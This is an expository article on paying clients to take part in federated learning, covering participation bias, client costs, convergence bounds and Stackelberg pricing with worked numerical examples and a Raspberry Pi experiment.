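# Paying clients to take part in federated learning: Stackelberg pricing, auctions and contracts compared

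## Federated learning and why clients may need to be paid

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties that hold it. These parties, called clients, may be phones, sensors, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated model, but never the data, to a coordinating server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in its "Hey Siri" voice trigger. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists further proposed uses in insurance, drug discovery and medical records.

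Clients supply their own data, electricity and network connections, but their owners may care little about the finished model and may refuse to take part without compensation. To compensate them, the server can post prices, hold an auction or offer a menu of contracts. Below, "client" means the device or organisation together with whoever makes its decisions.

### One round of federated averaging

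The standard algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen client adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error on a small batch of its own examples, then does the same with the next batch, often going through its whole dataset several times. It then returns its updated model. The server averages the returned models parameter by parameter, giving client k the weight nₖ/n, where nₖ is the number of examples at that client and n is the total. If only two clients take part, one with 600 examples and the other with 200, the first counts for three quarters of the average. The next round starts from the averaged model.

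Clients make repeated local passes to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and by having each phone compute more between uploads, they cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a method that communicates after every step. This uses less of the client's bandwidth but more of its computing power. Avent and colleagues describe a typical application on phones as involving 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days of training.

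### Phones, organisations and data that differ

Federated learning can be cross-device or cross-silo. In the cross-device kind, the clients are phones and sensors, and there can be up to ten billion of them. Only a fraction are available at any moment, 5% or more of those in a round fail or drop out, and a given device will probably take part only once in a task. In the cross-silo kind, the clients are roughly 2 to 100 organisations that are almost always reachable and that the server can identify individually. This difference affects payment, because an organisation such as a hospital can sign an agreement and build up a record over many rounds, while a server that deals with each phone only once has little chance to estimate what that phone's work costs or is worth.

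In both settings the data is usually not independent and identically distributed (non-IID), meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. If it were IID, each client would hold something like a random sample of the whole. Avent and colleagues describe several kinds of difference. People write the same word with different strokes. Some labels are common only in certain places, as kangaroos are in Australia. Photographs of parked cars in winter show snow only in some regions, and different people continue the same half-finished sentence with different words. Clients also hold very different amounts of data.

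A missing client does lasting harm because clients' data is non-IID. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two clients and a model that is a single number. The best value is 0 for the first client's data, 100 for the second's, and 50 for both together. If the second client never joins, training settles at 0, however many rounds the server runs.

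Partial participation also biases the result. A client's participation level is the probability that it joins a given round. Suppose the first client's is 1 and the second's is one half. If the server averages whichever models come back, half the rounds pull the number towards 50 and half towards 0, so it settles at 25 on average. If the server instead keeps each client's weight fixed and leaves out the absent client's update, the result is about 33. *Federated Learning under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability* (2023) shows more generally that, with fixed weights, each client counts in proportion to its weight and to how often it appears, so training converges to the optimum of the wrong objective.

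A server that knows the participation levels can correct for this. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, divide each client's update by its participation level, so an update from a client that takes part half the time counts double. This fails for a client that never takes part, because reweighting cannot recover data that never enters the training. A payment can persuade such a client to join.

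Xiang and colleagues also tested fluctuating availability, with 100 clients training a model to recognise photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell by over 10% when availability varied more from round to round. However, in their formula, larger swings also lower average availability, which fell from 9% to 5% in that comparison. The fluctuation may therefore not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

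Payment can itself cause bias if it attracts only some clients. Luo and colleagues object that many earlier schemes pay a fixed group of "valuable" clients and train only on their data. Gao, Tavallaie and Zomaya (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection*, had a similar problem when choosing phones by their carbon emissions. Always choosing the lowest-emitting phones would have excluded the data on the rest, so they set a minimum and a maximum number of times the server may select each phone.

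### What a client gives up

Energy is the easiest cost to express as a formula. *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (2025) splits the energy a client uses in one round into sending and computing. Sending energy is the transmitter's power multiplied by the sending time, which depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection. Computing energy is proportional to the number of examples and the number of local passes. A conversion factor turns the sum into money. All clients in a task send a model of the same size, so differences in cost come from their data, chips and connections.

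Federated learning uses most of its resources outside the server. Gao and colleagues cite measurements by Meta on more than a million clients, in which client computation produced 46 to 50% of the carbon emissions, network traffic nearly all the rest, and the server 1 to 2%. Emissions are at best a rough guide to cost, because they depend on how the local grid generates electricity.

Luo and colleagues also count as a cost the paid activities a client gives up while it trains. Someone has to collect the data and often label it, and Kong, Li and Zhou (2022) argue in *Incentivizing Federated Learning* that this expense, together with worries about privacy, leads clients to contribute less data than they have.

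The worries about privacy have some basis, because an update can reveal part of the raw data even though the data itself stays with the client. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple model with one input per word, the update reveals exactly which words the user typed. Such inferences are harder with larger networks, but still possible.

Hospitals, laboratories and companies also have to pay for regulatory compliance and infrastructure, as Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*. A company may also fear that its data will improve the model of a competitor that contributed less.

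### What a client gains, and when payment is unnecessary

The gain that needs no payment is a better model. A clinic with few patients may learn far more from a shared model than from its own records. The gain is not certain, though, and Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, work out for linear models when it appears. If K clients hold datasets of equal size, their formula for the shared model's error on new data reduces to

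error = A/K + (1 − 1/K) · S

where A is the error a client would have if it trained alone, which is large when its data is scarce or noisy, and S measures how much the clients' data differ. Take A = 10 and S = 4. Alone, a client has an error of 10; with one partner the error falls to 7, and with many partners it approaches 4. Swap the two numbers and the first partner raises the error from 4 to 7. A client with plenty of clean data and unusual circumstances can therefore lose by joining, even at no cost. The formula covers only linear models, but it shows why a server cannot assume that more clients always make a more attractive model.

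Clients who see no improvement may leave. In *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning*, Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022) simulated clients that each compared the shared model with one they had trained alone. Standard methods satisfied few clients, and many dropped out, leaving little data to train the shared model. A method designed to satisfy as many clients as possible reached test accuracy 22 to 40% higher for the clients in training. Because the simulated clients followed a fixed rule, the experiment is better evidence of how departures harm the model than of how often real clients would leave.

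Clients don't need to be paid if the shared model benefits them by more than taking part costs. Yashwanth and colleagues build a scheme on this idea. A client stays if the shared model performs better than its own on data it has set aside, and the server adjusts the averaging weights to keep as many clients as it can. The test leaves out the costs of computing and compliance, so a client that counts them would want a larger improvement before staying.

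Payment may also be unnecessary when clients would not notice the burden of training. Phone systems train only while the device is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and Avent and colleagues write that the user should never notice the process. For this reason, Yashwanth and colleagues accept the usual assumption that phones comply, and doubt it only for organisations. Luo and colleagues disagree, arguing that a company that trains a commercial model on its customers' devices is asking for a service in which the customers may have no interest. Much depends on who gets the model, because users benefit directly from a better predictive keyboard but not from a model that the company sells elsewhere.

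Unpaid participation can still be uneven. Phones tend to meet the conditions for taking part at night, so at any given hour most of the training data comes from places where it is night.

### Payoffs and hidden information

When the shared model is worth little to the client, its payoff is simple:

payoff = payment − cost

Any value the client gets from the model counts toward its payoff, and a client that values the model highly enough might even pay to join. The server's goal is to get the best model for a given spend. Luo and colleagues express this as minimizing expected error within a fixed budget, while Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, express it as maximizing the model's value minus total payments. Nobody knows the final error before training, so designers often substitute a convergence bound, which is an upper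 limit on how far the model can be from the best one after a given number of rounds. Zeng and colleagues add that maximizing the number of clients is a poor goal, since a few good clients can outperform many slow ones with bad data.

Setting payments is difficult because clients know things the server does not. A client's type is the private characteristics that matter to the server, such as its cost or data quality. Suppose one client holds carefully labelled medical images and needs €5 a round to cover its costs, while another holds blurred, mislabelled ones and needs €1. The server cannot tell them apart, so it offers each €3.

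The first client would lose €2 a round, so it stays out. For this client, the flat offer fails individual rationality, the condition that no client loses by taking part. The second client accepts and makes €2. The server gets the worse data because it could not tell which client had the better data, a problem economists call adverse selection.

If the server asks each client for its cost and pays the amount reported, clients have reason to exaggerate. A scheme is incentive compatible if each client does best by reporting truthfully or, where the server offers several options, by choosing the one meant for its type.

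Unlike adverse selection, which concerns clients' characteristics, moral hazard concerns their actions. Once the second client has agreed to €3, it could skip the training and return the model unchanged, and the server might not detect this. A client that does this is called a free rider. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) argues that when a scheme pays clients according to their own reports, a self-interested client does best by claiming excellent results and doing no training. So even a scheme that gets every client to reveal its true cost can end up paying clients that did no training.

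### Three ways to set the payment

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and followers respond to it. Usually the server leads by announcing a price, either one for all clients or a separate one for each, and each client then decides how often to join, or how much data or computing power to contribute. The server has to predict these responses when it sets the price. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, also describe the reverse, in which devices set prices and the server decides how much to buy.

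In a reverse auction, the server publishes the task and the rules, each client bids the payment it wants, and the server chooses the winners. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, call this the most common type of auction in the field. The rules may require the server to pay a winner more than it bid, which can remove a client's reason to inflate its bid.

Under contract theory, the server moves first and offers a menu of contracts, each specifying an amount of data or effort and the payment for it. Each client picks one contract or none. The server designs the menu so that clients of different types prefer different contracts, and a client's choice therefore reveals its type.

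## Estimating what a client's contribution is worth and what it costs

However the server sets payments, it needs an estimate of how much a client's work will improve the model and some idea of what that work costs the client. In an auction, the server learns about costs from the bids, but it still has to decide which bids are worth accepting. With posted prices or a contract menu, it has to estimate both value and cost before it makes an offer.

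### Why the server has to forecast

The server commits to payments before training, but it can find out how the participation it pays for affects the model only by training. Luo and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" problem. The server would have to train the model separately with each pattern of participation to learn that pattern's effect. With just 40 clients, each either joining or staying out, there are about a trillion patterns, so the server can't try them all.

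After training, the server can measure each client's contribution, for instance with Shapley values, which average how much the model improves when the client joins different groups of other clients. But clients want to know the terms before they decide whether to join, so designers use proxies that the server can learn easily and that should rise and fall with the quality of the model.

### Data quantity, label variety and speed

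The usual proxies for a client's contribution are the number of examples it holds and its computing or communication resources. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) uses data quantity to model a client's decision to join. Each client predicts the shared model's loss (a measure of its error) from the total number of examples held by participating clients, and joins if the expected improvement exceeds its cost.

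Data quantity is a reasonably good measure of a contribution's value when the data is IID, although each further example adds less. If the task is to estimate an average from independent measurements, the expected squared error is proportional to 1/n, so going from 100 to 200 measurements removes about 55 times as much error as going from 1,000 to 1,100.

With non-IID data, equal amounts can differ in value. Gao and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated clients 600 images of handwritten digits. The shared model reached 98% accuracy whether each client held a random sample of the images or images of six of the ten digits. With only two digits per client, accuracy fell to 95%, though a server that paid per image would have paid the same in all three cases.

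In *FLaaS*, Katevas, Perino and Kourtellis (2022) found larger differences on real phones. Their 144 paid participants each installed three small apps, and each app came with 150 photographs from a collection showing ten kinds of object. In one mode, the phone pooled the three apps' photographs before training. Accuracy was about 22% higher when every app had all ten kinds (the IID case) than when each phone had only three. When the researchers divided the ten kinds among the three apps, pooling still gave each phone all ten, and accuracy matched the IID case. In another mode, each app trained its own model and the phone averaged the three. With the ten kinds divided in the same way, each model trained on as many photographs as in the IID case but fewer kinds of object, and accuracy was 44% lower.

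Label variety is therefore a useful addition to quantity, but it doesn't show whether other clients have the same labels. Suppose nine hospitals hold scans of the same ten common diseases, and a tenth holds scans of a single rare one. A count of labels would rank the tenth hospital last, although only its scans can teach the model to recognise the rare disease. Clients also reveal something about their data when they report their labels, and tasks such as predicting the next word have no short list of labels to count.

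Computing speed affects how long a round lasts and whether a client's update arrives in time. *Green Federated Learning* (Yousefpour, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's production system, which drops any phone that takes longer than four minutes. But a fast chip is not evidence of good data, and choosing clients by their hardware can exclude whole populations. Yousefpour and colleagues warn against favouring phones with good energy profiles, because these phones are less common in the Global South.

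The number of clients is also a poor guide to what their contributions are worth. When Meta trained a next-word model on ten times as many phones at once, the phones used ten times the resources, but training was only 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Adding phones beyond 800 did not speed it up further. Katevas and colleagues received models from only 20 to 40 of about 100 phones, yet accuracy was close to that of a simulation in which all of them took part. Paying for additional clients may therefore add very little. But in the Katevas study, the researchers had distributed the training photographs themselves, so the missing phones held much the same data as the others. Losing a client with unusual data would reduce accuracy more.

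A server with suitable data of its own can also simulate the training to forecast the number of rounds, which companies commonly do, according to Yousefpour and colleagues. Multiplying that number by the clients per round gives a rough measure of total client work, and emissions in their measurements rose almost in proportion to it. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the data used in the simulation resembles the clients' data, which the server cannot inspect.

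### A convergence bound with participation levels

A convergence bound can take account of data quantity, differences in data and participation levels in one formula. Luo and colleagues derived such a bound for training in which each client decides independently, round by round, whether to join:

expected loss after R rounds − F* ≤ (1/R) · [ α · Σ (1 − qₙ)aₙ²Gₙ²/qₙ + β ]

The loss is an average over all clients' data, and the sum Σ runs over all clients n. The other symbols are:

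- F* is the lowest loss that any setting of the model's parameters can reach, so the left side is the gap between the trained model and the best one.
- R is the number of rounds.
- qₙ is the participation level of client n.
- aₙ is client n's share of all the training examples.
- Gₙ is a ceiling on the typical size of client n's gradients. A gradient shows how changing each parameter would change the loss on a batch of examples. The worse the model fits the batch, the larger the gradient tends to be.
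- α equals 8LE/μ², where E is the number of training steps a client takes per round, and L and μ describe the greatest and least curvature of the loss.
- β collects the sources of error that remain when every client joins every round. They include a poor starting model, noise from small batches and differences between clients' data.

With full participation, every 1 − qₙ is zero and the bound is β/R, so doubling the number of rounds halves it. With partial participation, the bound also includes the sum of the terms containing 1 − qₙ.

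The sum comes from dividing each update by the client's participation level, the correction that keeps the model unbiased. Suppose a client's update would move some parameter by m if the client joined every round. If it joins with probability q, the server moves the parameter by m/q when the client appears and by nothing when it does not. The average movement is still m, but its variance is

q · (m/q)² − m² = m²(1 − q)/q

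Replacing m with aG gives the client's term in the sum. The factor (1 − q)/q is 1 for a client that joins half the rounds, 9 for one that joins a tenth of them and 99 for one that joins a hundredth. As q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and the server needs more and more rounds to keep the same bound.

The formula also gives the value of a small increase in a client's participation level q, which lowers the sum at a rate of a²G²/q². For a client with aG = 1, raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the sum by 5, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by only 1/3. Doubling the client's share of the data, or its gradient ceiling, makes the same increase worth four times as much. The server therefore gains most by attracting clients that rarely appear, hold a lot of data and fit the current model badly.

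Luo and colleagues suggest estimating G by having participating clients report the sizes of the gradients they compute during training. Some training must therefore take place before the server can set accurate payments, and the server has no estimate for a client that has never joined. The method also relies on honest reports, since a client whose payment rises with G would gain by exaggerating it. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the server has complete information.

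### What the bound leaves out

A worst-case bound may not rank patterns of participation correctly. For example, one pattern might have a bound of 0.5 and a true gap of 0.05, while another has a bound of 0.4 and a true gap of 0.1. A server that chose the pattern with the lower bound would get the worse model.

The bound can also overstate a client's value. If two clients hold identical data, losing one of them may barely affect the model's predictions, but the bound still becomes infinite as that client's participation level approaches zero. This is because G measures the size of a client's gradients without comparing their direction with other clients' gradients. Mislabelled examples can also make a client's data seem especially valuable, because the model cannot fit them well and they may keep producing large gradients.

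The result requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. Some simple models, such as regularised logistic regression, have one, but neural networks generally do not. The bound also applies only to loss on the clients' training data, so it does not give accuracy on new examples or show which groups of users the model will serve badly.

Luo and colleagues present the bound as an approximation that takes little compute, and prices based on it did better than two simpler pricing rules in their experiment. The experiment used logistic regression, so the result is weaker evidence for neural networks.

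### Common cost models

In the simplest cost model, the cost per example is constant, so training on 2,000 examples costs twice as much as training on 1,000. *Scheduling Algorithms for Federated Learning with Minimal Energy Consumption* (2022) lists several papers that model energy or time this way. But a single constant will not suit every client. The same paper cites measurements in which the energy used for one prediction varied by a factor of 10 to 1,000 across devices and models.

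Other costs do not depend on the amount of data. Hu and colleagues combine enrolment, communication and loss of privacy into a fixed cost of joining. *Towards Energy-Aware Federated Learning on Battery-Powered Clients* (2022) separates the energy used for computing from the energy used for communication, and assumes that high-end, mid-range and low-end devices draw different amounts of power during training.

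Luo and colleagues model a client's cost of participating at level q as c·q², where c differs between clients, so joining twice as often costs four times as much. This doesn't fit electricity, because twice as many rounds use about twice the energy. It is more plausible for inconvenience. A phone's owner might not mind the phone training at night, but would want more compensation for training in the afternoon.

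A quadratic cost also makes participation rise gradually with the price. With a linear cost and no other benefit from the model, a client would join every round at a price just above its unit cost and none just below it. Luo and colleagues chose the exponent 2 to keep the mathematics manageable, but they say their theoretical results hold for any exponent above 1.

Some models also let the client choose its processor speed. The power a processor uses for computation is approximately C·V²·f, where C is its effective capacitance, V its voltage and f its clock speed. Designers can rarely read the voltage of each group of processor cores on a phone, so many assume voltage rises in proportion to speed, which makes power proportional to f³. A fixed amount of computation takes time proportional to 1/f, so it uses energy proportional to f². Under this model, doubling the speed halves the training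 time and quadruples the energy.

*A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) tested the assumption that power rises with the cube of clock speed on a Google Pixel 8 Pro and a cheaper Samsung A16. Between the lowest and highest settings of the Pixel's low-power cores, clock speed rose about fivefold but voltage by only about half. Measured power rose about sevenfold, whereas the cubic model implies a rise of more than 140-fold. At top speed, the cubic model overestimated the power of these cores by 959%, while a model that used the actual voltage came within 5%. At the lowest speeds, the cubic model underestimated power by more than 40%. A server that used the cubic model to reimburse energy would overpay clients that run fast and underpay those that run slowly.

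The same mistake can harm training. AnycostFL, a scheme that gives phones smaller models to keep them within an energy budget, shrank the models too far when it relied on the cubic formula, so training took more rounds and more energy to reach 80% accuracy. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper's abstract gives a factor of 1.4, but its results for images of clothing show a factor of about 5.

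Privacy costs need a different measure. In a poster on fair compensation for data, Kang, Pedarsani and Ramchandran define a client's payoff as its payment minus a privacy cost that depends on ε, a number from differential privacy. Differential privacy usually adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. When ε = 0, the data has no influence, so the client effectively contributes nothing. A larger ε generally makes the contribution more useful but exposes the client more.

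Differential privacy does not set a price for ε, because people value privacy differently. Designers also disagree about whether to count privacy alongside other costs. *Trading Data For Learning* (2020) compensates clients only for lost privacy and leaves computing and communication costs to later work, whereas energy-based models omit privacy.

### Measured costs and the payments people ask for

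The electricity for training a small model on a phone costs very little. Gao and colleagues measured the battery charge one client used in one round of training on three Pixel phones. It ranged from 0.294 milliampere-hours for handwritten digits to 7.98 for a larger set of colour photographs. On the same task, the charge used differed between phones by a factor of roughly two to three, and the oldest phone used the least. At an assumed household price of €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, even the most demanding session costs about a thousandth of a cent.

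Training larger models can use a noticeable share of a phone's battery. *Moss* (2025) proposes a way to train models of different sizes together and reports the energy a phone needs for the entire training process, including the network connection. The new method used 7.2 kilojoules on average, or 10.8% of a Huawei phone's battery. With an older kind of method and large models, the figure reached 79.6 kilojoules, about 1.2 full charges. At the same electricity price, that still costs less than one cent, so an owner is more likely to object to the drained battery than to the cost of electricity.

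In the study by Katevas and colleagues, participants reported no change in the battery in 73.7% of 3,780 survey responses, a somewhat lower charge than usual in 22.7% and a drastic change in 3.6%. About 91% reported no change in the phone's performance. The study had no comparison group whose phones did no training, so it is hard to know how many of the complaints had other causes. The participants had also agreed to take part for pay, and may have been more tolerant than other phone owners.

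Mobile data could cost more than electricity. A model with one million parameters, stored at four bytes each, takes up 4 megabytes, and a client normally downloads and uploads it once per round. A thousand rounds would transfer 8 gigabytes. This costs nothing extra on unmetered Wi-Fi but could use up a small mobile allowance. There is little evidence of what clients pay for this traffic.

People ask for much larger sums when they sell personal data. Benndorf and Normann (2018) ran laboratory experiments in which participants could sell their data for real money. About one in six refused to sell at all, and a similar share accepted €2.50 or less. Those willing to sell asked on average for €15 for their contact details and €19 for their Facebook data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* reports experiments in which people were less willing to share data when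 the recipient could also profit from it in a secondary market.

These results are only a rough guide to federated learning, where clients keep their data and send model updates. People might ask for less under those conditions, or might not trust that keeping their data makes a difference. There is little direct evidence of what they would charge for federated training on their own data, and the phones in the study by Katevas and colleagues trained only on supplied photographs. Phone measurements are also of little help in estimating what a hospital spends on staff time and legal review.

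For phone owners, the largest cost may be the loss of privacy or the inconvenience. The server can look up a phone model's energy use, but it cannot observe how much the owner minds either of these. Even a cost formula with the right form can therefore contain a parameter whose value only the client knows.

### A numerical example

A simple example with one such hidden number lets us compare the three ways to set payments. The server values each unit of training at 10, regardless of who supplies it or how many are supplied, so the example leaves out diminishing returns and differences in data quality. A client that supplies q units has a cost of c·q², where the hidden number c is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Since q is an amount of training, not a participation level, it can exceed 1.

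Suppose first that the server knows each client's c and pays exactly the client's cost. It then chooses q to maximize

10q − c·q²

A small increase in q adds value at a rate of 10 and cost at a rate of 2cq. The server should buy more until the two rates are equal, at q = 5/c.

| | Client with c = 1 | Client with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units bought | 5 | 2.5 |
| Value to the server | 50 | 25 |
| Payment, equal to the client's cost | 25 | 12.5 |
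| Server's gain | 25 | 12.5 |

Since the two types are equally likely, the server gains 18.75 per client on average, and the clients break even. No scheme can give the server a higher average gain unless some client takes part at a loss.

When only the client knows c, the server cannot simply ask for it and apply the same rule. A client with c = 1 could claim that its c is 2, supply 2.5 units at a true cost of 6.25 and collect 12.5, making a profit of 6.25 instead of the zero profit it would make by telling the truth.

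## Setting prices: the Stackelberg approach

The server announces a price per unit of training, and each client decides how much to supply. Clients don't have to report anything, so they have nothing to exaggerate, but the price is difficult to choose.

### Backward induction

Economists solve this kind of game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. The server first works out how a client would respond to any given price, then puts that response into its own payoff and finds the price that maximizes it. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which no client would gain by responding differently and the server would not gain by changing the price, given how clients respond.

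In the numerical example above, a client that supplies q units at price p earns

p·q − c·q²

A small increase in q brings in money at a rate of p and adds cost at a rate of 2cq. The client stops where the two are equal, so it supplies

q = p/(2c)

The server values each unit at 10 and pays p for it, so it gains (10 − p) · p/(2c) from each client. A higher price buys more units but leaves less gain on each one. The product (10 − p) · p is largest at p = 5.

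| | Client with c = 1 | Client with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units supplied | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Payment | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Client's cost | 6.25 | 3.125 |
| Client's profit | 6.25 | 3.125 |
| Server's gain | 12.5 | 6.25 |

The server gains 9.375 per client on average, half of the 18.75 it would gain if it knew each client's c and paid exactly the client's cost. Half of the difference goes to the clients as profit. The other half is lost because clients supply only half as much training as they would in that case.

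This loss arises because the server pays the same price for a client's first units, which cost the client little, as for its last. Knowing every client's c would not help a server that could only offer a price per unit, since the best price is 5 whether c is 1 or 2, and the server would still gain 9.375. A server that knew c could instead offer a package, such as 5 units for a payment of 25. Contract menus adapt such packages to the case where the server does not know c.

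The best price does not depend on c here because every unit is worth the same to the server and costs are quadratic. If each additional unit is worth less than the last, or if costs are not quadratic, the best price usually depends on the clients' costs.

### Early models: paying for speed and for local accuracy

*Motivating Workers in Federated Learning* (Sarikaya and Ercetin, 2019) puts a price on processor speed. The server waits for the slowest client in every round, so it pays clients to run faster. A client's energy cost rises with the square of its speed, so its best response is the price divided by twice a cost coefficient, as in the example. If the server puts enough weight on time, it spends its whole budget, split equally if the clients are identical.

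In Sarikaya and Ercetin's simulation of training on handwritten digits, adding clients first shortened the training, because the model needed fewer rounds, and then lengthened it, because each round took longer. With a fixed budget, having four times as many clients halves each client's speed, and the slowest member of a larger group also tends to take longer. Under the random training times they assume, going from 5 to 20 identical clients makes the average round about 3.2 times as long. The best number of clients was higher when the budget was larger or the target error lower.

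Their cost formula relies on the voltage assumption that measurements on a Pixel phone contradicted. Running that phone's low-power cores about five times as fast raised the energy for a fixed task only about 1.4-fold, while the formula implies a 25-fold increase. Because the extra speed uses so little extra energy, a paid client would probably run at full speed or not at all, and small price changes would have little effect.

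*A Crowdsourcing Framework for On-Device Federated Learning* (Pandey, Tran and colleagues, 2019) proposes paying each client for the accuracy of its local work. A client chooses a number θ between 0 and 1, where 1 means it made no progress on its local problem in that round and 0 means it solved the problem exactly. It receives r(1 − θ), where r is the reward rate, which is the same for every client. A lower θ takes more local computing but reduces the number of rounds.

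The number of rounds is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the highest value among the clients. If one client stops at 0.6 while the rest reach 0.2, training takes twice as many rounds as it would if all reached 0.2. To get more work from that client, the server has to raise the rate for everyone. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that separate prices are more efficient, but they chose a uniform rate because it requires less information and simpler calculations. They report a gain of up to 22% in the offered reward over a simple heuristic, which is a result about payments, not the accuracy of the final model.

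### A separate price for each client

Luo and colleagues set a separate price for each client's participation. The server announces a price Pₙ to client n, which chooses its participation level qₙ and receives Pₙqₙ. The server sets prices to minimize the expected loss after a fixed number of rounds while keeping its payments within a budget B. It predicts the loss with the convergence bound and divides each update by the client's participation level to keep the model unbiased.

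The server can calculate that level in advance because it knows the client's cost and therefore how the client will respond to the price. If it is wrong about the cost, it will correct the updates wrongly. Suppose it expects a client to join a quarter of the rounds and multiplies each of its updates by 4. If the client's cost is twice as high as the server thinks, the client joins only an eighth of the rounds, and its data counts half as much as it should. The server could detect the error from attendance records after enough rounds.

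A client with no interest in the model and a cost of cq² again chooses q = P/(2c). To get a participation level of q, the server must therefore set a price of 2cq and pay 2cq², which is twice the client's cost. This lets the server choose the participation levels directly and work out the prices afterwards. It minimizes

Σ (1 − qₙ)aₙ²Gₙ²/qₙ

subject to

Σ 2cₙqₙ² ≤ B

As before, aₙ is the client's share of the examples and Gₙ the ceiling on its gradients.

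The server has spent its budget well when moving a little money from one client to another would not lower the sum. Raising q lowers the sum at a rate of a²G²/q² and increases the payment at a rate of 4cq. The ratio of these two rates has to be the same for every client, so cq³/(a²G²) must be the same too, unless a client already joins every round. Two rules follow:

- The participation level is proportional to the cube root of a²G²/c.
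- The price is proportional to the cube root of a²G²c².

Clients with more data or larger gradients get a higher price and join more often. Clients with higher costs also get a higher price, but they join less often.

### Why costlier clients get higher prices

As an example, two equally informative clients (aG = 1 for both) have cost coefficients of 1 and 8. Neither is interested in the model, and the budget is 1.5. Under the rules above, the client with the higher cost gets four times the price and joins half as often as the other. The table compares these tailored prices with the highest uniform price the server can afford.

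| | Tailored, c = 1 | Tailored, c = 8 | Uniform, c = 1 | Uniform, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 4 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Participation level | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Payment | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Term in the bound, (1 − q)/q | 1 | 3 | 0.22 | 8.80 |

The participation term of the bound is 4 with tailored prices and about 9 with the uniform price. At the uniform price, most of the money goes to the cheaper client, which joins so often that further rounds from it add little. The costlier client joins only a tenth of the rounds, so each of its updates gets about ten times the weight, which makes training erratic. If a small sum were moved from the cheaper client to the costlier one, the costlier client's extra participation would lower the participation term about 64 times as much as the cheaper client's reduced participation would raise it.

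In the earlier example, both types got the same price because a unit of training was worth 10 whoever supplied it. Here, extra participation is worth more from a client that rarely takes part, and costly clients rarely take part unless the server pays them more.

The argument assumes the server needs both clients. The bound does not account for overlap between their data, so the server would spend two thirds of its budget on the costlier client even if both held the same examples.

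### Clients that want the model

A client may also want a good model for its own use. Luo and colleagues take the shared model's improvement over the one the client could train alone, multiply it by a number v that expresses how much the client cares about it, and add the result to the client's payoff. They measure the improvement on all clients' data, although a hospital would probably care more about results for its own patients.

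The client's response to the price then satisfies

P = 2cq − k/q²

where k is proportional to v and to a²G². Take c = 1 and k = 0.25. At a price of zero, this client joins half the rounds. A price of 0.89 raises its participation level to 0.7. The server can also set a negative price, which means that the client pays. At −0.76 it still joins 40% of the rounds, and the server collects about 0.31, which it can spend on other clients.

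Luo and colleagues derive a threshold for when this happens. Let m be the extra budget the server needs to lower the expected loss by one unit. The server pays clients whose v is below m/3 and charges those whose v is above it. In a simulation with 40 clients, none paid the server when clients did not care about the model, three did when the average v was 4,000, and five did when it was 80,000.

Other things being equal, clients that care more also join less, because the server lowers their price by more than their interest makes up for. This gives them a reason to hide their interest.

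Clients' willingness to pay the server comes partly from the convergence bound, which grows without limit as a client's participation level approaches zero. Under this bound, a client that cares about the model at all keeps joining, however much the server charges. A real client could refuse and use its own model, which limits what a server could collect.

Negative prices also make the server's problem harder to solve, because the budget condition is no longer convex and standard methods may stop at a suboptimal solution. Luo and colleagues therefore fix the clients' total cost, solve the easier problem that remains, and repeat this for a range of totals.

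### The test on 40 Raspberry Pis

Luo and colleagues tested the prices on 40 Raspberry Pis, small, cheap computers, with a laptop as the server. They used artificial data, handwritten digits from MNIST and handwritten lower-case letters from EMNIST. Each device held one to six kinds of digit or one to ten kinds of letter, and the amount of data varied greatly between devices. They compared the prices with a uniform price and with prices proportional to each client's amount of data, under the same budget. The table gives the time taken to reach a target accuracy, averaged over 20 runs.

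| Data | Luo and colleagues' prices | Data-weighted prices | Uniform prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 668 s | 759 s | 871 s |
| Digits (MNIST) | 411 s | 1,096 s | 1,767 s |
| Letters (EMNIST) | 1,412 s | 1,766 s | 2,645 s |

Training was fastest with their prices in all three cases. Compared with uniform prices, it took about 77% less time for digits, 47% less for letters and 23% less for the artificial data. Compared with data-weighted prices, the savings were about 62%, 20% and 12%.

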